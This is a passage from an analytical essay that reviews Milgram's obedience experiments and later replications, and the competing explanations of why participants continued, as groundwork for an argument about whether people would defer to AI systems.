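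### The instructions that obedient participants broke

Participants did receive one set of clear instructions at the start. The experimenter explained how to run the memory test and corrected their mistakes in a practice round. Robbins quotes him as then telling them, "It is very important that you follow this procedure exactly." A printed copy of the instructions stayed on the desk. If obedient participants were people who did what the experimenter said, they should have followed the procedure well.

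Kaposi and his colleague David Sumeghy checked this in *From legitimate to illegitimate violence*, published in *Political Psychology* in 2026. According to PsyPost, they took 136 complete recordings from four conditions close to the baseline and broke each shock into five steps. The participant had to read out the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch, and read out the correct answer.

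They counted two kinds of violation. An omission meant skipping a step, such as not announcing the voltage. A commission meant carrying out a step in a way that defeated its purpose. The main example was reading the next question while the learner was still shouting, so that he could not have heard it and was unlikely to answer. Every failure to answer meant another shock.

No obedient participant followed the whole procedure. They all pressed the switch every time, but on average they broke at least one rule in 48.4 percent of their shock sequences. Defiant participants did so in an average of 30.6 percent of their sequences before they refused to go on. Robbins adds that seven defiant participants made no mistakes before they quit. Obedient participants read questions over the learner's protests in 28.7 percent of the sequences where he protested, compared with 9.4 percent for defiant participants.

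The overall gap between 48.4 and 30.6 percent is less impressive than it looks. Violations were rare early in the session, when the learner was fairly quiet, and rose sharply once he began to protest. Defiant participants left early, so the quiet part made up more of their sessions. Suppose everyone broke a rule in 20 percent of the first ten sequences and 60 percent of the later ones. Someone who quit after fifteen shocks would average 33 percent, and someone who gave all thirty would average 47 percent. This difference is close to the gap Kaposi and Sumeghy found, even though the two people differ only in when they stopped.

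The figures for talking over the learner are better evidence. According to Robbins, obedient participants talked over the learner more often than defiant ones in every sequence in which the learner protested. These figures compare the two groups at the same point in the session, so they don't depend on who stayed longest. They suggest that the groups behaved differently while both were still giving shocks, and that those who later refused were more willing to let the learner finish.

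The experimenter rarely commented on the violations. Milgram had given him prods for participants who wouldn't press the switch, but none for those who forgot to read out the correct answer. By contrast, in Gibson's recording of the man holding down the learner's hand, the experimenter noticed that a switch hadn't buzzed properly and had the man give the shock again. One session from a different condition can't establish a pattern, but this is how we would expect the experimenter to act if he cared about the shocks and not about the memory test. A participant could have drawn the same conclusion.

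Kaposi and Sumeghy go further, arguing that the scientific setting that was supposed to justify the shocks broke down during the session, leaving the violence without any justification. They argue that the experimenter's silence contributed to this, and they compare it to coercive control, a term from research on domestic abuse for dominating someone without explicit threats, such as by isolating them or making bad conditions seem normal. On this reading, participants were less free to stop than they appeared, and "willing obedience" is the wrong description.

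The recordings show that the memory test broke down and that the experimenter let it happen, but they can't show why participants broke the rules, as Kaposi and Sumeghy acknowledge. Anxiety, stress, forgetfulness or a deliberate way of coping could each explain the lapses. A man who is sweating and trembling while someone screams next door will probably forget to read out the right answer, whether or not anyone is controlling him. Violations stayed frequent after the learner went silent, which suggests that the screaming alone didn't cause them. But the silence was probably about as stressful, since to participants it could mean that the learner was unconscious or dead.

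The comparison with domestic abuse is also strained. Participants had only just met the experimenter and lost nothing by refusing. That doesn't rule out coercion, since people can feel trapped when they are not. But the recordings would sound much the same if participants merely found it very awkward to stop.

### Premise 1 without the orders

The wording of premise 1 is consistent with most of this, because it says that people will *follow* an authority, and someone can follow without receiving an order. But the premise usually brings to mind a person whose conscience gives way to a command, and that picture doesn't fit the evidence. In Milgram's sessions, the pressure came mostly from a calm experimenter who expected participants to continue and politely said so when they hesitated. Under that pressure, people continued a harmful act, often while objecting and ignoring his other instructions.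 "They follow orders" is a bad description of this behavior, although many participants did do what the experimenter wanted because he wanted it.

According to The Psychologist, Burger and his colleagues think Milgram's results are less evidence of obedience than of a general tendency to act out of character in certain circumstances, which need not include an authority giving orders. If they are right, the argument about AI doesn't require a system that commands people, since a mild prompt to continue might be enough. But the argument also becomes harder to make, because if participants' behavior depended mostly on the circumstances in Milgram's laboratory, a system that merely looks authoritative may have little effect on someone who can close the window and leave.

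## How often people comply in later experiments

Milgram changed his procedure more than 20 times, and the share of people who went to the last switch varied between versions. Later researchers have mostly shortened the procedure or moved it to a new setting, so their figures are harder to compare with his than they look.

### Milgram's own variations

Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 of Milgram's conditions and checked the numbers against the handwritten data sheets in his archive. (Nick Haslam is not the Haslam who ran the online study of the prods.) They left out two conditions in which going to 450 volts meant defying the experimenter. Of the remaining 740 participants, 323 went to the end, a full obedience rate of 43.6 percent. This average depends on which conditions Milgram happened to run, so the differences between conditions are more informative:

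| Condition | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switches while the participant read out the words | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| The learner protested from the next room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| The experimenter left and gave a phone number | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| The learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| The participant chose the strength of each shock | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

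To explain these differences, Haslam and his co-authors described each condition by 14 properties, such as whether the experimenter stayed in the room. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each property changed the odds of going to the end when the others stayed the same. Eight of these properties mattered. People went to the end more often when the experimenter told them to raise the shocks and when someone else pressed the switch. They did so less often when two experimenters disagreed, when other teachers refused, when the experimenter was away, when the learner was close by, and when they knew him. The eighth property was the legitimacy of the person in charge. Unexpectedly, with the other properties held constant, people went to the end more often when that person seemed to be just another volunteer.

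That last result weakens the case for premise 2, which says that people comply because someone appears to have authority. The usual evidence for it is the condition in which a supposed volunteer took over and only 4 of 20 participants went to the end. But that man only suggested raising the shocks, and nobody had put him in charge. In a similar condition, the experimenter gave a supposed volunteer the job of choosing the shock levels, and 11 of 20 went to the end. Haslam and colleagues think the first man failed mainly because participants had no clear direction, not because he lacked authority. They also warn that the legitimacy result may be unreliable. And the second man arguably got authority from the experimenter, so the comparison doesn't show that authority is irrelevant.

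Milgram tested prestige more directly by moving the experiment from Yale to a dingy office in the industrial city of Bridgeport, where 19 of 40 people went to the end. He had run the same script twice at Yale, with a different pair of actors each time. In one run 26 of 40 people went to the end, and in the other 20 did. Textbooks often compare Bridgeport with a Yale rate above 60 percent, but the lower Yale result differs from Bridgeport's by only one person. The gap between the two Yale runs could itself be due to chance, since any rate based on 40 people is rough.

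Clear direction had the largest effect. When the experimenter let participants choose the shock level, 12 percent went to the end, compared with 49 percent when he told them to raise it. The fourth prod worked badly, but it told people who had already refused that they had no choice, which is different from telling people what to do next. Participants who chose the level could also do everything the experimenter asked without going above 15 volts, so they had no need to refuse him.

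Several of the properties in the analysis varied in only one condition, a weakness that more participants wouldn't have fixed. For example, Milgram used friends and relatives as learners in a single group of 20, and the regression can't separate the effect of friendship from anything else unusual about that group.

### Stopping at 150 volts

Ethics rules put an end to full repeats of the experiment in the United States for decades. Jerry Burger found a way to run part of it. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, recruited 70 adults and stopped every session at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. In the basic version, 70 percent were willing to go on after hearing this. In Milgram's most similar condition, the figure at the same point was 82.5 percent. The difference is well within what chance could produce. (Burger's other participants first saw someone else refuse,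 a variation that belongs with the evidence on defiance.)

Burger had to infer how many of his participants would have continued to 450 volts. In Milgram's condition, 33 of 40 people went past 150 volts, and 26 of those 33, or 79 percent, continued to 450. If the same share of Burger's participants who were willing to go past 150 volts had done so, about 55 percent of all his participants would have reached 450.

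Some evidence supports treating 150 volts as a turning point. In the psychologist Dominic Packer's 2008 analysis of eight of Milgram's conditions, 37 percent of the people who refused at some stage did so at 150 volts, compared with 11 percent at 315 volts, the next most common point. But Elms (2009) points out in *Obedience Lite* that the other 63 percent stopped elsewhere. The 79 percent figure also depends on the learner's script. In Milgram's first condition, the learner made no sound at 150 volts, everyone went past that point, and only 65 percent finished.

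Elms, who helped Milgram run the first sessions in the summer of 1961, suspects that Burger's precautions raised the rate of compliance. Burger turned away people who had heard of Milgram's studies, who might have been the most likely to refuse, and people who seemed likely to find the experience upsetting. He also gave a sample shock of 15 volts, which Elms describes as "a slight tickle", instead of Milgram's 45. But Burger told participants repeatedly that they could leave and keep their $50, which should have made refusing easier. Nobody can say how far these changes offset each other.

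Arthur Miller, a psychologist who has written at length about the obedience experiments, finds the reasoning for stopping at 150 volts convincing. But in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram”* (2009), he calls a direct comparison of Burger's results with Milgram's "ill advised and unnecessary". He thinks Milgram's two main findings were that many people continued and that they did so in severe distress. Burger's sessions ended before most of the distress would have appeared. His screening removed well over half of the volunteers, including those most likely to show strain, and he reported nothing about how the rest felt. Miller also notes that the fourth prod contradicted the promise that participants could leave.

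For premise 1, the missing distress matters more than the exact percentage. The premise requires people to continue while thinking it is wrong, and a man who gives one more shock after a first complaint may not think so yet. Elms mentions earlier studies in which participants obediently ate a stack of bitter crackers. A session that stops at 150 volts is more serious than that, but we learn much less from it than from Milgram's about what people will do to someone who is screaming.

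### Higher rates in Poland

Psychologists at SWPS University in Poland have used a similar short procedure in a series of experiments and found higher rates of compliance. In the standard version run by Grzyb and Doliński, 36 of 40 people pressed all ten switches up to 150 volts. *Authority Knows No Gender* (Grzyb, Doliński and Cantarero, 2025) compared a male and a female professor as the experimenter. Ninety percent of participants complied with the man and 88 percent with the woman. According to Petrova (2026), in *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication*, 80 volunteers took part, 40 with each professor, so the difference is one person.

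The two studies measured obedience differently, so these figures don't show that Poles today are more obedient than Americans were in 2006. The Polish sessions ended when the participant pressed the 150-volt switch, whereas Burger counted people as obedient only if they were willing to go on after the learner's response to that shock. If the Polish learner also waited until after that shock to demand release, the sessions ended just before the moment at which Milgram's participants most often refused. Burger's 79 percent therefore shouldn't be applied to the Polish figures.

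The Polish studies are more useful for comparing versions of the same procedure. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, Grzyb and Doliński (2017) told some participants that they would later swap places with the learner. This gave them reason to fear revenge, but they complied as much as the other participants. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that in a separate experiment with 160 people, participants obeyed more when the experimenter was physically near. This agrees with Milgram's results, although the conditions may have differed in more than distance.

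In *Doubting the power of prestige*, the same team (Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues, 2025) varied where the study took place and how they presented it to participants. Neither made a significant difference, according to the abstract quoted in *Replicating Milgram*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. Together with the Bridgeport figures, this is evidence against the view that people comply mainly because of a famous institution's name.

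Findings of "no difference" are weaker evidence, though, when nearly everyone complies. If nine in ten people press the last switch for any authority, a more impressive one can't add much. Groups of 40 are also too small to rule out moderate effects, so the study could easily have missed a true gap of ten points between the male and the female professor. Grzyb, Doliński and Cantarero ran a second study online, in which 793 people imagined taking part, and again the professor's gender made no difference. But people predict behavior in this situation poorly, as the Yale students' guesses before Milgram's first condition showed.

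### A television host in charge

The laboratory experiments all had a scientist in charge, so they can't show whether other kinds of authority would be as effective. Beauvois, Courbet and Oberlé (2012), in *The prescriptive power of the television host*, replaced the scientist with the host of a French game show. They rented a real studio, hired a television crew and brought in an audience of about 100. Participants thought they were helping to test a pilot episode. Each received 40 euros and knew they couldn't win more.

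Each participant asked an unseen contestant questions and punished wrong answers with shocks that rose from 20 to 460 volts. The host was a weather forecaster from a national channel. She had prods much like Milgram's, plus a last one in which she asked the audience for its opinion and it called for the game to go on. In the standard version, 26 of 32 people (81 percent) went to the end. In a version where participants expected the programme to be broadcast, 13 of 18 (72 percent) did.

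The researchers planned three versions of the show, but compliance was so high that they added a fourth, in which the host walked off at 80 volts. Only two of its seven participants continued to the end. This fits Milgram's results with an absent experimenter, but the sample is very small. The seven were also the participants left at the end of the schedule, so they may have differed from the others.

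The experiment shows that people will do this without a scientific purpose or a scientist to reassure them. The host was a weather forecaster with no special knowledge of electric shocks, so participants had little reason to defer to her on whether the shocks were safe. They could still have trusted the television company, since broadcasters don't normally let contestants die in front of an audience. The host's promise that "we are taking all responsibility for this" may have encouraged that trust. As in Milgram's case, we can't tell from the high compliance rate how many participants thought they were doing serious harm.

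Only one of the 16 people who heard the host's appeal to the audience gave in. These 16 had already resisted four other prods, so, like the people who heard Milgram's last prod, they were an unusually stubborn group.

### A learner whom everyone knew was fake

Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, removed the deception. The learner was a life-sized, computer-generated woman shown on the walls of a virtual-reality room. Participants knew she wasn't real and no one was getting shocks. The experimenter sat beside them and told anyone who hesitated that they could stop whenever they wanted, but that it was best for the experiment if they went on.

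Twenty-three people saw and heard the learner complain, and 17 of them gave all 20 shocks. Another 11 communicated with her only by text and received no protests, and all of them gave every shock. The researchers excluded one person from the first group who had stopped after five shocks. Including that person, 17 of 24 finished, or 71 percent.

These figures aren't obedience rates in Milgram's sense, and Slater and colleagues say they didn't set out to study obedience. Pressing the button wasn't wrong, so participants who carried on were barely, if at all, overriding their consciences.

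The experiment matters more to the dispute over whether Milgram's participants believed in the shocks. Twelve of the 23 people who could see the learner had wanted to stop, compared with one of the 11 who couldn't. Heart rates kept rising during the session among those who could see her, but not among the others. When she stared at them in silence near the end, they waited a median of 23 seconds before calling her answer incorrect, compared with 7 seconds for those who couldn't see her. Some repeated the question, as if she might not have heard it. One woman said she had to keep reminding herself that nobody was getting hurt.

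Doris and his colleagues had argued that Milgram's participants would not have been so upset if they had known the shocks were fake. Slater's participants did know, and many were upset anyway, so ordinary signs of stress don't prove that someone believed the shocks were real. But the strain was milder than in Milgram's laboratory, so the argument still has some force, especially for his worst cases of trembling and uncontrolled laughter.

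### Real shocks

The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar used real shocks instead. For *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021), she recruited 180 volunteers in pairs. One person acted as the agent and the other received the shocks, and they swapped roles halfway through. Caspar first adjusted the current with each person until it was mildly painful but bearable. The agent then sat alone and heard recorded instructions over headphones, "give a shock" or "don't give a shock", while a screen showed the other person's hand twitching after each shock.

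There were 64 orders to give a shock, so Caspar could measure how often each person refused instead of waiting for one final refusal. In some versions the agent also earned five cents per shock. In others Caspar told participants that the task was for measuring muscle activity in their fingers. She had made this reason up and attached electrodes to make it convincing, so the design deceived these participants about the purpose of the task, though not about the shocks.

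Agents who heard the reason, which took a minute to explain, refused 20.4 percent of the orders to shock, and those who heard none refused 43.3 percent. Money had a similar effect. Agents refused 25.1 percent of the orders when Caspar paid them five cents for each shock, and 45.4 percent when she didn't pay.

Most of the agents also had a round in which they could choose freely. They gave shocks in 32 percent of those trials, whereas they obeyed 68 percent of the orders to shock. The orders increased the harm, but by less than these percentages suggest, because there were 96 free trials and only 64 orders to shock. The agents gave about 31 shocks by choice and about 44 under orders.

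Disbelief in the pain can't explain these results, because participants had felt it themselves or were about to. But the results can't show that people were doing something they thought was seriously wrong. Both people in each pair had signed a consent form in front of the other, and both would take a turn at each role. One participant explained that he had given only the level of pain he would have accepted himself, which seems a decent reason. The volunteers' average age was also under 23, and most studies of this kind have used students. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* points out that obedience may matter less to such people than to soldiers, who live in a hierarchy and have a duty to follow orders.

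Comparison with Caspar's earlier experiments shows even more clearly how much the design matters. In those, which used a fairly similar task, only 27 of about 800 people disobeyed her. In the new experiment, which she designed to produce more refusals, 108 of the 180 people said they had deliberately disobeyed.

### Nurses and doctors' orders

None of these experiments closely resembles ordinary work. A Dutch study came closer. A supposed head of personnel told participants to upset a job applicant during a test, and Beauvois and colleagues report that almost everyone did. Two experiments in American hospitals are even closer to receiving expert advice at work.

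In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "Dr Smith" telephone 22 nurses on their wards. He asked each of them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, and said he would sign the order when he arrived. The label on the box gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose. The drug was not on the ward's approved list, and hospital rules did not allow nurses to take such orders by telephone. Twenty-one of the 22 prepared the dose, which was actually harmless, and set off to give it before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would not have given the drug.

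Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson changed several features in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (1977). The drug was Valium, which nurses knew well, and the caller used the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff. The nurses could also talk to colleagues before acting. This time only 2 of 18 were ready to give the excessive dose.

Rank and Jacobson changed both the nurses' familiarity with the drug and their chance to consult, so we can't tell which made the difference. Nurses may also have become more willing to question doctors in the eleven years between the studies. With 22 nurses in one study and 18 in the other, neither percentage is precise, but a fall from 95 percent to 11 percent is far too large to be explained by small samples.

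The first result is also harder to classify than Milgram's. Nurses routinely follow doctors' instructions, and usually they should. A nurse may have been obeying the doctor, deferring to him or simply relying on him, depending on whether she noticed the excessive dose and what she made of it. Rank and Jacobson's nurses knew enough about Valium to recognise the mistake and had people nearby who could confirm it. That knowledge and support would reduce unthinking reliance as much as obedience.

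### What 65 percent describes

In laboratories in three countries, a television studio and a hospital, a large share of people did what someone in charge asked, often to a degree outsiders would not have predicted. Milgram's general finding has therefore held up well, but there was little reason to expect his 65 percent compliance rate to hold, and it has not. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists portray human nature, draws on Russell's archival work to argue that Milgram repeatedly adjusted his procedure to produce high compliance before the main experiments began. The 65 percent rate comes from 40 men in a situation he had designed for that purpose. If he had first published the condition in which participants chose the shocks themselves, his best-known figure would have been 2.5 percent.

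## Explanations of why participants continued

Milgram's conditions show which changes raised or lowered the rate of full obedience, but not why anyone continued. According to an article from McGill University, Milgram first suspected that obedient participants had chosen to cooperate with the experimenter, but later decided that they had submitted to the experimenter and given up their agency. Psychologists have since proposed other explanations and still disagree. This matters for premise 2, that people respond to the appearance of authority, because that appearance is important in some explanations and almost irrelevant in others.

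### The agentic state

In his 1974 book, Milgram argued that people can act in two modes. In the autonomous mode, a person directs his own actions. In the agentic state, he feels like an instrument for carrying out someone else's wishes and doesn't feel responsible for the result. Some accounts, including FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, add that he becomes insensitive to the victim's suffering, which is hard to believe because participants sweated and trembled, and most often refused when the learner first demanded to be let out. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend Milgram's theory, leave this claim out. They say participants knew they were doing serious harm and felt terrible about it, but didn't feel fully responsible and couldn't bring themselves to withdraw.

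If obedient participants felt like mere instruments of the experimenter, as Milgram thought, they should have put most of the responsibility on the experimenter. Milgram asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the experimenter, the learner and themselves, in shares adding up to 100 percent. Defiant participants held themselves mainly responsible. Obedient ones gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves. The difference between the groups is in the direction Milgram would expect, but obedient participants blamed the experimenter much less than his explanation implies.

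Grzyb and Dolinski reply that participants gave these ratings afterwards, when they had begun to reflect and blame themselves, and that they may have felt less responsible while giving the shocks. That is possible, but someone who believes he has just given a stranger 450 volts also has a strong motive to blame the man who told him to do it. The ratings could therefore just as well overstate how much responsibility participants had shifted to the experimenter during the session.

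A more recent experiment raised the same problem for the theory. Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023), in *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, asked people to shred live bugs in a secretly altered coffee grinder. Participants were more willing to do it when the experimenter simply demanded it than when he reminded them that they were free to choose. They felt worse after being told to shred bugs than after being told to shred other objects. Yet those who obeyed accepted responsibility for the bugs' supposed deaths, according to Research in Bavaria (2023). Killing a bug is much less serious than electrocuting a man, and it may be easier to accept responsibility for.

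Other evidence fits Milgram's explanation better. Obedience was highest in the condition where someone else pressed the switches, which presumably made it easier for participants to feel that the shocks were not their doing. In Caspar's experiment with real shocks, volunteers who felt more responsible refused more orders. She also reports an earlier study in which people felt less responsible when they obeyed orders than when they were free to decide. These results support the idea that people's sense of responsibility affects whether they obey, but they can be explained without a special mental state that people enter and leave.

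Grzyb and Dolinski tried to change how responsible participants felt. They point out that Milgram's "teacher" never taught anything. The learner memorised the word pairs, and the participant only tested him and punished his mistakes, as an examiner would. A teacher is partly to blame when a student fails, so Grzyb and Dolinski expected people who had taught the learner to be less willing to shock him for wrong answers.

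Forty people took the usual role, as examiners. Another 40, the teachers, first spent about eight minutes in a room with the learner, teaching him eight pairs of syllables until he could answer quickly and without errors. Both groups then followed the same shortened procedure. Thirty-six of the 40 examiners (90 percent) reached 150 volts, compared with 31 of the 40 teachers (77.5 percent). The difference was not statistically significant, since a gap at least this large would occur about 13 times in 100 if teaching had no effect.

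Grzyb and Dolinski still think the gap suggests a real difference, because the teachers' odds of refusing were 2.61 times the examiners' odds. But the plausible range for that ratio ran from 0.73 to 9.32, and a ratio below 1 would mean that teachers refused less. In their Bayesian analysis, the results for who reached 150 volts were about seven times as likely if teaching made no difference as if it did. They have better evidence that the experimenter had to prod teachers to continue more often than examiners. That difference was statistically significant but small, with a median of half a prod for teachers and none for examiners.

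Even if teaching did make people more reluctant, feeling responsible may not have been the reason, because nobody asked participants how responsible they felt. The teachers might instead have come to like the learner. Grzyb and Dolinski doubt this, since in other studies a short time spent together did not reduce obedience, but they accept that it needs a proper test. They suggest adding a group that does a jigsaw puzzle with the learner and then tests him without having taught him. A simpler possible explanation is that the teachers had just watched the learner get everything right, so when he began making mistakes under shock, they had good reason to think that the shocks were causing the mistakes and that the exercise was pointless.

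### Engaged followership

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher, who helped run the online study of the prods, argue that participants continued because they identified with the scientific goal and the experimenter who represented it, not because they handed over control. On this account, which they call engaged followership, participants stopped when they identified more with the learner as a fellow member of the community. *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* (2012) argues that tyranny may depend on people identifying with authorities who present vicious acts as virtuous.

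The engaged followership theory conflicts with premise 1, which describes a man who knows that what he is doing is wrong and does it anyway. An engaged follower may have reservations, but on the whole he thinks he is doing the right thing, because he has been misled about what is worth doing.

The first test, published in 2012, used Milgram's existing results. Reicher, Haslam and a colleague described his conditions to social psychologists and first-year psychology students, and asked how much each condition would lead a participant to identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Across the conditions, obedience had a strong positive correlation with expected identification with the experimenter and a strong negative correlation with expected identification with the learner.

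But the raters were guessing about people they had never met, in a study they knew was about Milgram. Many of the psychologists must already have known roughly how his conditions turned out. Le and Caspar (2026) add in *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms* that the raters received 80 out of 100 as an example of a high score for identification with the experimenter, which may have suggested what the researchers expected.

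Grzyb and Dolinski find another problem in the ratings. The expert raters thought participants in the New Baseline condition would identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, yet 62.5 percent went to the end. They say this contradicts the theory, and it does contradict the simplest version, in which people side with whomever they identify with more. But the correlation only requires that obedience rise and fall with identification across conditions, and one condition that doesn't fit can't refute that.

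*Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) restaged the experiment with 14 professional actors to measure identification in people who had been through the procedure themselves. A film director helped each actor develop a character, drawing partly on the actor's own life. The actors knew that their characters had volunteered for a psychology experiment, but not what it was about. They walked into a copy of Milgram's laboratory, where seven went through the New Baseline condition and the others went through four of Milgram's variations.

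Every actor gave at least 195 volts, and the average maximum was about 300. Nine of the ten who heard the fourth prod refused to go on. Afterwards, the actors rated how much their characters had identified with the experimenter and with the learner. Those whose characters identified more with the experimenter relative to the learner tended to give higher voltages, with a correlation of 0.56.

With 14 people, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.84. Most of the correlation also came from feelings about the learner. Identification with the learner alone correlated at −0.59 with the highest shock, while identification with the experimenter alone correlated at 0.36, which was not significant. The actors also gave their ratings after the session, and one who had just refused to hurt the learner would naturally say that he identified with the learner.

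So the restaging supports the half of the theory about the learner better than the half about the experimenter. A 2020 virtual-reality experiment, *An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality*, also supports the half about the learner. Participants who had experienced harassment from the victim's position were later less willing to go along with a Milgram-style procedure, and the researchers think this is because they identified more with the learner. It is unsurprising, though, that people who feel for a victim are less willing to hurt him, and the distinctive claim of engaged followership is that people will do more harm for a cause they believe in.

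### Does the cause make a difference?

*Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) tested this claim with the online task in which people choose insulting words for increasingly pleasant groups. Some participants thought they were helping neuroscience and others social science. Earlier research had found that people take neuroscience more seriously, so the researchers expected participants to put up with more for its sake.

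In the first study, with 198 postgraduate students, the neuroscience group got through an average of 22.8 of the 30 photographs and the social science group 18.1, a moderate effect. In the second study the averages were 27.5 and 25.8, and the difference was barely significant. Birney and colleagues had recruited 520 people for that study but left out 124 because their comments didn't clearly show that they had understood the task. When the researchers included everyone, the effect disappeared. The third study, with 382 people, found no difference.

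Birney and colleagues suggest that the pandemic explains the third result. They collected the data in December 2020, when governments were relying on changes in people's behavior to slow the spread of COVID-19 and social science was getting a lot of attention. They had foreseen this problem, so they asked participants to rate how important each field was. The scores were almost identical, at 7.7 out of 10 for neuroscience and 7.8 for social science.

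This is a fair reply, but the researchers didn't ask about importance in the first two studies, so nobody can tell whether the pandemic changed anything. Participants in the third study also still rated neuroscience as the "harder" science, and the researchers had used that rating in the earlier studies to check that the two descriptions were working.

The researchers then approached the question differently in a fourth study. If the pandemic had merely raised the standing of social science, people who saw the task as more scientific should still have gone further. Among 306 participants, the correlation between how scientific they thought the task was and how far they went was 0.01. Birney and colleagues emphasise indirect links. For instance, people who saw the study as more scientific were happier to have taken part, and happier people had completed more photographs. But participants answered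 these questions after they had finished or quit, and people who have just given up on a task are probably less happy with it.

The strongest evidence against the theory that participants continued out of commitment to science comes from the Polish study of prestige, in which neither the location nor the stated purpose significantly affected obedience. Grzyb and Dolinski report that participants who were told the memory test was purely commercial market research obeyed just as often as those who thought it was for science. The French game show had no scientific purpose either, and most of its participants still went to the end. Milgram's obedient participants also often broke the rules of the memory test, which one would expect people committed to science to follow.

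Defenders of engaged followership have a possible answer, which Le and Caspar also consider. People may identify with whatever project they have joined, whether it is a scientific study, a product test or a television pilot. If so, swapping science for marketing wouldn't lower obedience. But this makes the theory much harder to test, because almost any task that people agree to do will count as a cause. It also gives up an argument that Birney and colleagues make from Milgram's own results, that obedience fell in Bridgeport because the setting was less scientific. (The fall may in any case have been due to chance.)

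Le and Caspar examined identification directly, using Caspar's method with real, mildly painful shocks. Their 70 participants in Ghent came from a wide range of national backgrounds. Participants were ordered to give a shock in two thirds of the 96 trials. They refused in 22.4 percent of all trials, or about a third of the orders to shock. Afterwards they answered 14 items about the experimenter, such as whether they felt strong ties with her, and the researchers split them at the median into high-identification and low-identification groups.

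The two groups refused at almost the same rate. In Le and Caspar's Bayesian analysis, the data were about five times as likely if identification made no difference as if it did. Several of Caspar's earlier studies, including research in Rwanda, had also found no reliable link.

This is a real problem for engaged followership, but not a decisive one. The "low" group averaged 4.46 out of 7, slightly above the scale's midpoint of 4, so the study mostly compared weak identification with the experimenter to strong identification. Le and Caspar also chose a sample size suited to detecting a very large effect, so they could easily have missed a modest one. And they asked about identification with the experimenter rather than with science. Participants thought they were doing a social decision-making task, which had no great scientific purpose to believe in, so Haslam and Reicher could argue that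 the experiment gave them no cause to follow.

Felt responsibility was a slightly better predictor. Participants who felt more responsible refused more often, though the simple correlation, 0.28, was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of correlations they had tested. As with Milgram's ratings, the direction of cause is unclear, because someone who had given many shocks could have played down his responsibility afterwards to feel better about himself. The clearest patterns involved general attitudes. People who scored high on right-wing authoritarianism, or who thought respect for authority was an important part of morality, refused less. This suggests that authority itself does matter to some people, whatever they think of the person exercising it.

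### The difficulty of stopping to someone's face

Russell, who has written on Milgram's archive, and his colleague Künstler suggest that many participants completed the session because they dreaded a confrontation. To stop, a participant had to tell the experimenter to his face that he wouldn't continue. Milgram himself wrote that participants were afraid of appearing "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they broke off.

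If people continued mainly to avoid a direct confrontation, they should stop far more often when stopping doesn't require one. Künstler compared Milgram's conditions on this point in a 2024 paper. Grzyb and Dolinski report that an average of 54.61 percent of participants went to the end in conditions where stopping required a direct confrontation, against 11.25 percent in conditions where it didn't. This gap is much larger than any found in the experiments on engaged followership.

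This is still only a comparison of old conditions, sorted by someone who could see each one's results. The conditions also differed in other ways. For example, when the experimenter left and gave instructions by telephone, participants no longer had to face him, but his absence might also have weakened his authority or made them feel more responsible. Defenders of the agentic state theory could explain the low obedience rate in that condition just as well.

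Doliński and Grzyb (2024), in *Obedience to authority as a function of the physical proximity*, propose a similar model in which the participant is torn between not wanting to hurt the learner and not wanting to let down the experimenter. The nearer either man is, the harder it is to hurt or disappoint him. Götz and colleagues suggest that people who have agreed to take part feel they would be breaking a promise if they stopped. This would explain why reminding participants that they were free to choose helped them stop, because someone who has permission to stop isn't breaking a promise.

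On these accounts, participants could think the experiment was wrong, feel responsible for what they were doing and not care much about science, and still continue because they couldn't face saying no. The other theories don't easily explain such cases. These accounts also fit the way many participants argued with the experimenter without leaving. They weaken premise 1 the least, because these participants would be acting against their own judgment.

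But people also carry on when there is nobody to confront. In Le and Caspar's experiment, participants were alone in a room and could refuse by pressing a different button, yet they obeyed about two thirds of the orders to shock. In the second study by Birney and colleagues, 269 of 396 people working on their own computers insulted all 30 groups, although every screen had a button for stopping. Fear of making a scene can't explain why these people continued, but they also had less reason to stop, because both tasks involved far less harm than Milgram's participants thought they might be doing.

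### From a harmless first step

A fourth explanation, which the psychologist Gilbert put forward in 1981, is that the shocks increased in small steps. The first was 15 volts, which did little more than let the learner know he had made a mistake and was easy to agree to. Each shock after that was only slightly stronger than the last. A participant who wanted to stop at 300 volts had to explain, at least to himself, why 285 had been acceptable. Psychologists call the general effect the "foot in the door", meaning that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

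Researchers could test whether the small steps kept participants going by asking some people to begin with a strong shock. Milgram's published conditions don't help much with this question, because the switches rose in the same small steps in all of them. For the same reason, the steps can't explain why obedience rates differed so much between conditions. They also can't have been enough to produce obedience on their own, since participants who chose the shock level themselves had the same machine and the same harmless first switch, and all but one of them stopped before the highest shock.

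Small steps are also not always necessary. The shocks in Le and Caspar's experiment stayed at one strength. The nurses in Hofling's study received a single order for an excessive dose, and nearly all were ready to follow it. The gradual increase may still have mattered in Milgram's laboratory. It could have brought people to a point they would never have agreed to at the start, and something else, such as the awkwardness of refusing, could then have kept them from stopping.

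### What the explanations predict about AI

Participants may well have continued for different reasons, and one person may have had several. But the explanations lead to different predictions about people who work with AI systems. The predictions below are based on experiments in which humans gave the instructions, so experiments with robots and AI supervisors are needed to test them.

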